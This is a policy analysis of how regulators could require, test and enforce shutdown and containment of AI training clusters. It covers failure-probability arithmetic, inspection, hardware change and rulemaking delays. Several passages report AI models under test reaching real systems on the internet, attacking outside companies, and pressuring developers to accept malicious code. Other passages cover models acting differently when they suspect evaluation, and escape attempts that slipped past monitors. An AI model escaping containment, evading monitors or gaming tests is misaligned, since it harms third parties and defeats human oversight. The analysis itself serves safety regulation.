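The models in these cases did not have to defeat a barrier because Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, had provided an environment with working internet access. Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that there was no internet access, and they mostly mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. One model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later.

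The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic considers this pattern encouraging but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

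Meta made a similar disclosure on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service. Meta attributed the model's internet access to a configuration error by Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no sandbox escape.

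### Which rule would have applied

Most of the shutdown duties in the American and British proposals apply only when a company offers a system to others, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The AI Kill Switch Act also has an exclusion for structured testing that a company could have invoked. The EU code does cover unreleased models during development, but its security section mainly protects them from theft and tampering, while in these incidents other organizations needed protection from the models.

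A containment rule written for tests could have taken several forms:

| Rule | OpenAI's environment | Irregular's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests in a sandbox with no direct internet access | Would probably have passed | Would have failed, if an inspector tried the connection |
| Run tests on a network with no outside connection at all | Would have failed, because of the internal service | Would have failed |
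| Allow no unapproved traffic from a test to reach an outside system | In breach from late May | In breach from April |
| Limit outgoing data to a small fraction of the weights | Might well have passed | Might well have passed |
| Write and follow a plan for how isolation could fail | Depends on whether the plan covered the internal service | Depends on whether the developer or Irregular had to write it |

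The first two rules are both prescriptive, yet they give opposite results for OpenAI. The weaker one specifies the visible barrier but doesn't cover a way around it. The stronger one would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had obeyed it, though the agents could still have attacked OpenAI's own machines. It would also make testing harder, because staff would have to copy in all the necessary software beforehand. Anthropic adds that tests with internet access are more realistic and wants the industry to discuss whether that realism is worth the risk.

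The outcome-based version would have covered any route out, including one nobody had thought of. But OpenAI was already failing to meet that standard in May, and its staff had seen some of the evidence. A rule would have helped only if it also required them to act on that evidence. For example, it could require an operator to stop a test after any unexplained outside connection and find the cause before restarting. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop testing about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

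OpenAI has since adopted something similar. Its monitoring system reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This requirement is more specific than the main shutdown duties in the American and British proposals, and a regulator could check compliance against the log of alerts.

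These monitors existed in July, but OpenAI was not running them on the test. It believes its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing how this one happened.

Irregular's part in two of the disclosures raises the question of who owes the duty. Anthropic chose to handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but a law can't rely on every developer doing so. A contractor that works for several developers can also repeat the same mistake for each of them. A regulator could inspect such a contractor directly, and would probably learn more from that than from reading each developer's plan.

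### Measuring how often a model leaves its sandbox

Developers could also measure how a model behaves when its containment is weak. Suppose a developer tests three models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts the scenarios in which each one uses files or credentials from outside the sandbox. An older model does so in 40 percent of scenarios, and two newer ones in 3 and 3.5 percent (these figures are invented).

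A rule could cap this rate at, say, 5 percent and let developers decide how to train their models to meet it. The older model would fail and the two newer ones would pass. An outside tester could try to reproduce the result, which isn't possible with a promise that a model is safe.

The newer models' rates of 3 and 3.5 percent would be 30 and 35 cases in 1,000 scenarios, a difference that chance could easily produce. The fall from 40 percent would be far too large for chance to explain, though part of it could reflect models recognizing that they are in a test.

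A low escape rate can also add up over many tasks. If a model had an independent 3 percent chance of leaving its sandbox in each scenario, the chance of at least one escape in 23 scenarios would be about 50 percent. This figure does not predict how often escapes will happen in practice, because real tasks may be much less likely to prompt an escape and real sandboxes should be stronger. In Anthropic's review, 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, led to unauthorized access, affecting three organizations.

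The rate also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the July test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and controls from its public products. A rule would have to specify whether to test the model with these protections. If a model will run without them in the laboratory, the developer should measure the rate without them.

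A regulator could use the escape rate to decide how strictly a developer must contain a model, rather than as a pass-fail test. A model that left its sandbox in 40 percent of scenarios might have to stay on a network with no outside connection. If the rate were 3 percent, the regulator might allow a monitored connection with an automatic cutoff. The regulator should also consider what the model can do, because one escape by a very capable model could cause more harm than many by a weak one.

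## How a regulator could test and enforce each kind of rule

A regulator needs to know whether a shutdown would work before anyone depends on it. An inspector who visited the hypothetical cluster could learn quite different things under each form of rule:

| Form of rule | What the inspector does | What the visit establishes | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Finds each switch and traces its wiring | The equipment is there | Whether it works and stops every accelerator |
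| Outcome-based | Orders a stop and times it | The cluster stopped in, say, eight minutes that day | How often a stop would fail |
| Capability | Asks the operator to show a method | Some method exists | How slow or unreliable is too slow or unreliable |
| Management-based | Reads the plan, questions staff and checks records | The operator did the analysis and follows the plan | Whether the plan would work |

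The timed stop gives the best evidence, but it is only one observation. An operator whose shutdown fails 20 percent of the time would still pass a single trial 80 percent of the time.

### Estimating how often a stop would fail

Chemical plants and refineries also depend on devices that sit unused for years and then have to work. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for functional safety, covers the electrical and programmable ones. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when something goes wrong. Under the standard, the operator identifies a hazard, decides how reliable the protection must be, designs the equipment to that level and keeps testing it for as long as the plant runs.

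The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which are bands for the probability of failure on demand. SIL 1 covers one failure in 10 demands down to one in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The bands apply to low-demand devices, which Chemical Processing's *Safety Instrumented Systems* defines as those that have to act no more than once a year. An emergency shutdown fits that definition, but a limit on outgoing data has to work continuously. The standards use failures per hour for continuous functions, according to the Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF. A law that covered both shutdown and containment would therefore need two kinds of reliability figure.

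A stop control can develop a fault that nobody notices, such as a seized relay. Let λ be the number of hidden faults it develops per year, and T the number of years between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance of a hidden fault is zero. After t years it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The chance rises in a nearly straight line to λT just before the next test, so its average over the whole interval is half of that:

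Average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

If equipment develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one every 50 years, and is tested yearly, the average chance that it has a hidden fault when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1 percent. Quarterly tests reduce this to 0.25 percent. An outcome-based rule could set the percentage and let the operator choose between better equipment and more frequent tests. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry, as requiring operators to base their test frequency on this kind of calculation.

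The formula holds only if every test reveals every hidden fault, staff repair faults quickly, and emergencies come at random times. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls the assumption about tests "overly optimistic" for many applications. For AI, the assumption about timing is doubtful too, because a system that could read the maintenance records might choose to act when the stop control was broken.

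The calculation also covers only random equipment faults. It leaves out a bug in a halt command, which exists in every copy of the software and will cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 is best known for its numerical targets, but it handles software mainly by prescribing how engineers develop and check it.

### How many trials would prove it

A regulator could ignore fault rates and count successful stops. If a stop fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that p is below 1 percent, the regulator needs enough trials that a system with a 1 percent failure rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. So 0.99^n must be 0.05 or less, and n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.1. The regulator therefore needs 299 trials without a failure, or 2,995 to show with the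 same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Longest interval between tests, at 0.02 hidden faults a year | Failure-free trials needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | About 10 years | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 year | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 5 weeks | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 4 days | 29,956 |

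If one of the trials fails, the regulator needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the 1 percent figure. Ten annual trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 percent.

The interval column looks much easier because the formula treats the fault rate as known. Knowing that rate requires many years of counting hidden faults in similar equipment, so for a new kind of shutdown system the rate of 0.02 would be a guess. A SINTEF guideline for oil and gas installations describes how operators can correct such guesses by recording failures, recalculating the rate and changing the test interval.

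An inspector could check the same records at an AI cluster. Suppose the operator assumed 0.02 hidden faults a year for each of its 160 UPS output breakers. It should find about three a year. If it found nine, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because at the assumed rate nine or more would turn up in less than 1 percent of years. The observed rate would be about 0.056 faults per breaker per year, and the operator would have to test roughly every four months instead of every year to keep the same reliability.

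Regulators could also pool results from clusters with the same shutdown design. A hundred such clusters could complete 300 trials in a year by holding three each. If none failed, that would be good evidence for the design, though one badly maintained site could still go unnoticed.

### The price of a full stop

The earlier examples assumed that an accelerator earns $3 an hour, but recent prices for the newest chips are higher. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for a group of recent chips that includes one cheaper consumer card. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, raised its price for Nvidia's B300 to $9.50 an hour in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

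Assuming a restart takes six hours, a full stop of 60,000 accelerators loses 360,000 accelerator-hours. That is worth about $2 million at $5.45 per accelerator-hour, or $3.4 million at Nebius's price. Long contracts at lower prices would reduce an operator's loss, and losing unsaved training work would increase it. At the median price, a full trial costs about as much as one day of the smaller fine in the AI Kill Switch Act.

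One trial a year is practical, since it would take six hours, less than 0.1 percent of the year. But proving a 1 percent failure rate by trials alone would be impractical, because the 299 stops required would keep the cluster out of use for 75 days and cost about $590 million. The 2,995 stops required for the stricter figure would take more than two years, by which time the operator might have replaced some of the equipment.

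A law should probably specify the trials to be run rather than a budget for them, because chip rental prices change too fast. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rental prices for Nvidia's B200 had risen 120 percent since January. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* reports a much smaller increase, from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. If the government had to compensate operators for trials, it could base the payments on the daily price assessments that S&P Global Energy has begun publishing for four Nvidia chips.

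### Partial tests, component tests and drills

*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, shows how much partial tests can help between full ones. Its example is a valve that develops 0.016 hidden faults a year, in a plant that stops only once every four years. If staff test the valve only during those stops, it fails 3.2 percent of the times it is needed. If they also move it part of the way every three months, they find most of the faults that would make it stick, and the figure falls to 1.5 percent. But a partial movement can't show whether the valve closes completely, and the faults it misses would keep the figure at or above 1.4 percent even if staff repeated the partial test every hour.

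The same arithmetic works for a cluster. Suppose that of the 0.02 hidden faults a year, 0.015 arise in the breakers and wiring of individual power pods. The other 0.005 arise in parts that only a full stop exercises, such as the link that sends the order to all 40 pods at once. Quarterly pod tests and a full stop every two years would give:

(0.015 × 0.25 ÷ 2) + (0.005 × 2 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.7 percent

That is better than the 1 percent achieved with yearly full stops, and it requires half as many full stops. The reduction in downtime disappears if every pod test interrupts computing, because four rounds of pod tests would then interrupt about as much computing as four full stops. Staff could avoid this by testing during planned maintenance or, at sites with duplicate power paths, by opening one path while the other carries the load.

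Component tests are even cheaper. A workshop could open a new breaker 299 times in a day or two to show whether the design works when the breaker is clean and recently used. Salem's breakers failed because of wear and poor lubrication, so this test would have missed the cause. Component tests are most useful for rejecting bad designs before anyone installs them.

Drills test the people, who may well be the slowest part of a shutdown. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing took unauthorized action on the real internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute ended the running tests and quarantined the machines within about an hour of a security alert. That is a respectable time for an unexpected emergency, but about six times the ten-minute limit. Staff presumably spent some of that hour working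 out what had happened.

Testing the staff and the equipment separately can therefore give a false pass. If staff took seven minutes to authenticate an order and the batteries then took five to run down, each step would look fast enough, but the full shutdown would take 12 minutes. A tabletop version of the exercises in the rejected British amendment would measure only the staff's part. An inspector should time at least some trials from the arrival of the order until the last accelerator stops.

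### Tests that depend on the model

An AI model may be able to tell a test from a real emergency, which a circuit breaker can't do. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in a test before its release, considered that it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Any test of whether a model obeys a halt instruction or stays inside its sandbox has to allow for the model suspecting that it is being tested.

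In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Suppose it suspected a test in 96 percent of trials and never in a real emergency. If it disobeyed 25 percent of real halt instructions, it would disobey only 1 percent of those in trials. The regulator would then need about 7,500 failure-free trials, instead of 299, to show that the model disobeys fewer than 1 percent of real instructions. If the model suspected a test in every trial, more trials wouldn't help.

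A model can consider a possibility without acting on it, so the 96 percent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

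In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured its developers to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is a simulation, so a failed test of a model is more informative than a passed one.

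Automatic monitoring that triggers a stop has a related weakness, because the monitor can miss the behavior that should trigger it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which a monitor could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 percent of escape attempts by a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

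The best way to test compliance with a shutdown rule is to test shutdown equipment that works without the model's cooperation. The operator could give human testers the same credentials and network access as the model and have them try to block the shutdown. They could find a method that the model might use, although a very capable model might find one they missed.

### Protecting the stop control

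A control that can stop 60,000 accelerators is an attractive target for saboteurs and extortionists. The operator can make it harder to misuse by requiring two signals, but then either signal can prevent a stop by failing. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives formulas for several arrangements. The results below assume yearly tests and 0.02 hidden faults a year in each channel, with one fault in ten disabling all the channels at once:

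| Signals needed to stop the cluster | Probability that a stop fails | Forged signals an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single channel | 1% | One |
| Either of two | 0.11% | One |
| Both of two | 2% | Two |
| Any two of three | 0.13% | Two |

Requiring two of three shutdown signals costs more than accepting either of two, but it is almost as reliable and prevents a single forged or accidental signal from stopping the cluster. In both arrangements, faults that disable every channel cause most of the remaining failures. The formulas don't cover deliberate attacks, and an intruder who found the same flaw in every channel would defeat the extra protection. The three channels should therefore use different equipment and credentials, and at least one should have no network connection.

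Inspections also create risks. A regulator's collection of wiring diagrams for every large cluster could be used to plan sabotage, so inspectors might do better to study the diagrams on site and leave them there. A test mode that blocks the real stop could also be left on by mistake after a trial, so the inspector should confirm that the stop is enabled again before leaving.

### What inspectors would have to know

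An electrician can check prescribed switches. Testing a timed stop also requires someone who can tell a halted accelerator from one that is waiting for work. Testing a model requires specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire. The regulator could use outside testers, but it should choose and pay them itself, because a tester that relies on the operator for its next contract has a reason to pass the operator.

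Judging a plan takes the most skill, although some useful checks are simple. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI of a generic AI developer, pieced together from public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researchers found no publicly named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. Someone inside each company may well have that job. An inspector could ask who it is, then call that person in the middle of the night to check that they can be reached.

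Other weaknesses take more expertise to find. OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents arrived about 30 minutes after a session, according to the same article. A plan could require operators to stop a model within ten minutes of an alert and still be far too slow if the alert came half an hour late. An inspector who checked only the ten-minute limit would miss the delay before the alert.

### The generators in New Jersey

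Breaches of equipment rules can be easy to see. On September 22, 2026, New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million over 62 natural gas generators at a data center it is building in Vineland for Nebius. The state requires permits for generators of 37 kilowatts or more. CBS News' *New Jersey hits Vineland data center with over $1 million fine* lists these at 1,982 kilowatts each, enough together to have powered the whole hypothetical cluster.

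Outsiders noticed the generators before state inspectors did. A farmer spotted "some type of unit" in satellite images, and a resident raised the matter at a public meeting in February, according to Infobae's *Un centro de datos recibe multa de 1,1 millones de dólares* (2026). State inspectors had seen no generators in December but saw them on July 29. In August, reporters flew a thermal drone beside the site and found 45 of the 62 running, which brought the generators to wide public attention.

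The state needed to show little more than that the generators were there and DataOne had no permits. Even so, it took almost eight weeks after the inspection to issue the fine. WHYY's *Vineland data center accused of operating natural gas generators without permit* reports that officials first asked the company for more information. Simon (2026), in *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*, adds that the state gave DataOne 45 days to get permits and let it run the generators in the meantime. DataOne disputes the finding. The fine equals little more than three hours of the hypothetical cluster's revenue at $5.45 per accelerator-hour.

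Because the breaches were visible, residents could also enforce the law themselves. Local campaigners and the environmental group Earthjustice announced they would sue under the federal Clean Air Act, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents plan to sue data center over unpermitted natural gas engines*. But even a visible breach may go unpunished if the government wants the cluster to keep running. SpaceXAI installed 69 generators without permits for its Colossus 2 data center, and the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over them because the site "supports mission-critical operations," according to Tom's Hardware's *New Jersey hits Microsoft-linked AI data center with record fine*. SpaceXAI later agreed to remove the generators over more than a year.

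A missing shutdown switch would be much harder to spot than 62 truck-sized machines, because the switch would be indoors, where neither a farmer nor a drone could see that it was missing. Equipment rules are easy to enforce only if someone can go inside and check. A drone with a thermal camera might be more useful for checking whether an emergency stop worked, since a stopped cluster's cooling equipment should give off much less heat.

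### Who has to prove what

An outcome-based rule without trials is harder to enforce. Suppose an operator must be able to stop its cluster within ten minutes but has never tried, and no emergency has occurred. With no actual shutdown as evidence, the regulator would have to prove that one would have taken longer than ten minutes, and engineers on each side would probably disagree.

A breach is even harder to prove when the rule limits the probability of failure. If the limit were 1 percent and the evidence showed a 5 percent chance of failure, the operator would be five times over the limit, but a court could not find it more likely than not that the operator would have missed the target. The law would have to define the breach as an excessive probability of failure or as the lack of a recent successful trial shutdown. The lack of a trial shutdown is much easier to argue about in court because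 a trial shutdown leaves a record.

Regulators can enforce numerical limits when measurements exist. WHYY's *Vineland data center fined more than $1 million* notes that Virginia had just fined a Microsoft data center $2.5 million for exceeding emissions limits. Generators produce emissions whenever they run, but a shutdown system may go years without producing evidence of whether it works.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, requires no tests and does little to fill that gap. It lets the Secretary of Homeland Security fine a company only after finding a violation, with notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill doesn't say who bears the burden of proof, but American agencies normally bear it when they seek a penalty. The Secretary must consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily, which gives operators some reason to report faults.

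New Jersey's permit rule puts more of the burden on the operator, who must get approval before running a generator. A shutdown law could similarly require a one-year certificate that depended on a successful trial, with test records for the parts the trial did not cover. If the certificate lapsed, an inspector could prove the breach from the expiry date alone. The operator would also have to pay for the evidence, which is reasonable because it controls the cluster and knows most about it.

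This would give a slow regulator considerable power, since each day the hypothetical cluster stood idle waiting for a certificate would cost about $7.8 million at $5.45 per accelerator-hour. The law could let an operator keep running for a fixed period if it requested its trial on time and the regulator failed to send an inspector. An operator that missed or failed its trial should not get this extension.

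## How fast fixed designs go out of date

A shutdown rule that names equipment works only while operators still install that equipment. Manufacturers of AI hardware bring out new designs every year or two, while American safety agencies have often taken several years to issue a rule. Some parts of a shutdown system change much more slowly than others, so a legislator can be specific only about the slower-changing parts.

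### What has changed since 2023

NVIDIA's (2023) design guide for the H100 generation puts 32 accelerators in an air-cooled rack drawing 40.8 kilowatts. For the next generation, the GB200, NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows 1.2 megawatts for eight racks, or about 150 kilowatts each. For the 2026 generation, Vera Rubin, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* plans for 227 kilowatts per rack. Operators must convert to full liquid cooling to use Vera Rubin, according to DataCenterNews. The research firm TrendForce expects 660 kilowatts for its successor, Rubin Ultra, 魏 reports in *輝達800V電源架構Q3起備貨 Rubin Ultra世代擴大採用*.

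| Generation | Accelerators per rack | Power per rack | Cooling | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2023) | 32 | 41 kW | Air | 200–240 volts AC to each system |
| GB200 (2024) | 72 | About 150 kW | Liquid and air | AC to the rack, 54 volts DC inside it |
| Vera Rubin (2026) | 72 | 227 kW | Liquid | Usually 54 volts DC inside the rack |
| Rubin Ultra (2027 or 2028) | 144 | About 660 kW | Liquid | 800 volts DC to the rack |

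The voltage has to change because delivering more power at the same voltage takes more current. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a metal bar that carries 5,000 amps at 54 volts, or 270 kilowatts. That is enough for Vera Rubin, but Rubin Ultra would need more than 12,000 amps at 54 volts, compared with about 825 amps at 800 volts.

The move to 800 volts also rearranges the equipment a shutdown rule might name. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* describes three layouts. In 2026, a cabinet beside the racks converts the building's AC supply to DC. In 2027, one power center will supply a whole row of racks. A later layout supplies the hall from 4.8-megawatt power blocks. By 2029, Nvidia hopes to convert medium-voltage AC directly to 800 volts DC, without the usual transformers and switchgear.

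The sample prescriptive rule in the first section, which requires a switch for the UPS output breakers, would still make sense in the 2026 layout. But NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a long-term design with large batteries at the grid connection and fast-acting capacitors near the racks. A hall built that way might have no conventional UPS modules for the switch to control, even if its operator could shut it down easily.

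A cluster that used fewer, larger power blocks might be easier to stop. The hypothetical cluster has 160 UPS modules, but 21 power blocks would supply the same 100 megawatts. If each breaker had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking, the chance of at least one sticking would fall from 15 percent to about 2 percent. However, each stuck breaker would leave about 2,900 accelerators running instead of 375.

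Rules that count accelerators also become outdated. The power figures in Nvidia's 2023 guide imply that 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling. Supermicro fits 1,152 Vera Rubin accelerators into each 5 megawatts, so the same 100 megawatts would run only about 23,000, but the newer site would be much more capable. Nvidia projects in a datasheet that Vera Rubin can train a given large model with a quarter as many accelerators as the GB200. A rule for clusters of at least 50,000 accelerators would cover the older site and miss the newer one, while a threshold in megawatts would cover both.

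Product names change even faster. NVIDIA announced one rack as the Vera Rubin NVL144 and renamed it the NVL72 before it shipped. By July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis was using "NVL144" for a different rack, Kyber, which will hold Rubin Ultra. A rule written in 2025 for NVL144 racks would have applied to the wrong machine a year later.

A regulator can't rely on announced designs. Nvidia had planned to start full production of 800-volt data centers together with its Kyber rack in 2027. SemiAnalysis expects Kyber to slip to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*), though Nvidia denies the delay (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had canceled a fallback design after cloud companies objected to its layout (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed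 until 2028*). A regulator who had prepared a rule for the fallback would have wasted the work.

### Training in several buildings at once

The standard cluster has also grown. Nvidia's full configuration had 1,016 accelerators in the H100 guide, and the GB200 version extends to 9,216 and beyond. But it may matter more for shutdown rules that a training job no longer has to run in one place.

In ordinary training, accelerators exchange results at every step, so one failure can stall the whole job. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, divides the accelerators into groups that each train their own copy of the model. A central program collects updates from the groups that are working, combines them and sends the result back. If a group fails, the others continue, and the failed group catches up when it returns.

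The researchers simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. Training ran 42 percent of the time with all the chips in one group and 99 percent of the time with eight groups. The experiments used only thousands of real chips, so the figures for 2.4 million chips come from a model of failures.

If each group were in a different building, an emergency stop at one building would register at the others as an ordinary fault, and their groups would keep running. Stopping the central program wouldn't halt the groups either, because they don't wait for it, so the operator would have to stop every group.

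Other researchers have evidence from smaller models. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports that models with 7 billion and 9 billion parameters, trained on distributed GPUs, matched ones trained centrally with similar resources. The hypothetical cluster's model is more than 100 times larger. Still, a rule that treats one building as one cluster could become outdated even if the building's wiring stays the same.

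### How long American agencies take

The best figures on rulemaking come from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took almost eight years (93 months) on average, ranging from 15 months to about 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed the long timelines on procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict review by the courts.

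The formal part of the process, from the published proposal to the final rule, averaged 39 months. Congress or a court had set deadlines for nine of the standards, which took an average of 55 months from start to finish. For at least three of the nine, Congress had also waived some of the usual procedures.

Agencies often miss such deadlines. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the national highway safety agency, NHTSA, to issue 22 rules. By 2022 the agency had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

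Simple rule changes can go faster. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes three trucking rules that the government proposed in May 2025 and finalized about 13 months later, in June 2026. All three were deregulatory, and one removed a duty the agency considered redundant. A new shutdown design would need more testing and would probably attract more opposition.

### When a rule never catches up

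In a simple model, a new design appears every G years, and a rule that fits it follows L years later. The rule is then out of date for the first L years of each cycle, or a fraction L/G of the time. If L is at least as long as G, the next design appears by the time the rule is ready, so the rule is always out of date.

Nvidia released the GB200 generation in 2024 and Vera Rubin in 2026, so G is about two years for a rack. The table also assumes ten years for a hall's power system and 30 for a basic manual switch. The percentages show how much of the time the rule would be out of date:

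| Time to issue the rule | Rack (G = 2 years) | Power system (G = 10 years) | Manual switch (G = 30 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months: trucking rules, from proposal | 54% | 11% | 4% |
| 39 months: OSHA average, from proposal | Never catches up | 33% | 11% |
| 55 months: OSHA standards with deadlines, whole process | Never catches up | 46% | 15% |
| 93 months: OSHA average, whole process | Never catches up | 78% | 26% |

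The model is too pessimistic if the regulator starts before the hardware arrives. Nvidia presented its 800-volt plans in October 2025, and TrendForce expects large-scale use in 2028. A regulator who published a proposal that same month and took 39 months would finish about seven months after mid-2028. But preparing a proposal takes time, and if the regulator starts early, the manufacturer may still change its plans.

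The model underestimates how long a finished rule takes to change anything in a building. TrendForce put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years in mid-2025, and described similar problems with switchgear. If a rule took 39 months to finish after it was proposed and the required equipment took another 30 months to arrive, an operator could not install the equipment until almost six years after the proposal.

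L/G also applies only to new clusters. A rule written for GB200 racks still fits a hall of GB200 racks until the operator replaces them. But if operators kept racks for six years and a new generation arrived every two, three generations would be running at once. A rule written for one design would then fit about a third of the racks if the generations were equally common.

### What changes slowly

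Manufacturers can redesign a shutdown system's connectors, voltages, rack layouts and product names without asking anyone, and these parts change fastest. Some functions last longer. In 20 years, an operator will probably still need a way to disconnect the accelerators by hand, and a stop that doesn't depend on software will still be useful if an AI system has taken over the software.

A durable rule could require that one person at the site be able to cut all power to the accelerators by hand, without using any computer. It prescribes manual control that doesn't depend on software, but leaves the voltage and breakers to the designer. It would apply equally to UPS modules, rack batteries and 4.8-megawatt power blocks.

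Even this wording depends on assumptions about the hardware. Capacitors near the racks can supply power for a few seconds after a breaker opens, so the rule should allow a short delay. Direct current is also harder to interrupt than alternating current, because alternating current falls to zero many times a second, which helps a breaker put out the electrical arc. The 800-volt specification that StorageReview describes requires connectors with mechanical locks so that nobody can pull them apart under load. Unplugging a rack by hand would therefore be a poor emergency stop, and the operator would need a breaker made for direct current.

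The emergency power-off button has survived repeated revisions of Article 645, which supports the idea that functions outlast designs. But a manual switch could work exactly as designed and still fail to stop a model that had spread to four buildings.

### Changing a finished cluster

Nvidia's plans suggest that operators can often replace racks without rebuilding the power system. According to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, the 2026 conversion cabinet needs no changes to the building's electrical system. Nvidia wants to sell the new racks and gives no installation cost. But the existing UPS breakers would stay in place, and they would still cut the power as long as the new cabinets held no substantial batteries.

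Replacing the breakers themselves would be more disruptive. Suppose a new rule made the operator of the hypothetical cluster replace the breakers in all 40 power pods, and each pod was out of service for two days. At $5.45 per accelerator-hour, the lost revenue would be about $390,000 per pod and $16 million for the cluster, excluding equipment and labor. A site with duplicate power paths could avoid much of this loss by replacing the breakers on one path at a time.

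Jason Hoffman of the data center company Switch told Malik that the main cost of a failed breaker or pump is the revenue lost while expensive computers are offline. A regulator that replaced a required design every few years would cause a similar loss each time, so it should probably require most new designs only in new clusters. Existing clusters could keep their equipment as long as it passed a timed trial.

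### Standards cited by reference

Legislators can combine a fixed design with some room for change in several ways, such as citing a technical standard from a private body. When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it told the agency to adopt existing industry standards within two years and let it skip the usual procedures. OSHA quickly adopted hundreds of requirements from about 200 standards. GAO found that by 2012 the vast majority had never changed, despite decades of new technology.

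As of August 2026, OSHA's *Incorporation by reference* still lists a crane code from 1943 and a boiler code from 1949. OSHA may have kept some old editions on purpose, because a tank built to a 1949 code can remain in use for a long time. But before OSHA can enforce a newer edition, it has to publish a document in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Even removing an outdated reference takes work. In November 2004, OSHA tried to delete five, explaining that nobody would lose any protection (OSHA, 2004), but the final rule came almost ten months later (OSHA, 2005). Citing a standard took little work at first, but the agency then had to keep checking it, which it mostly did not do.

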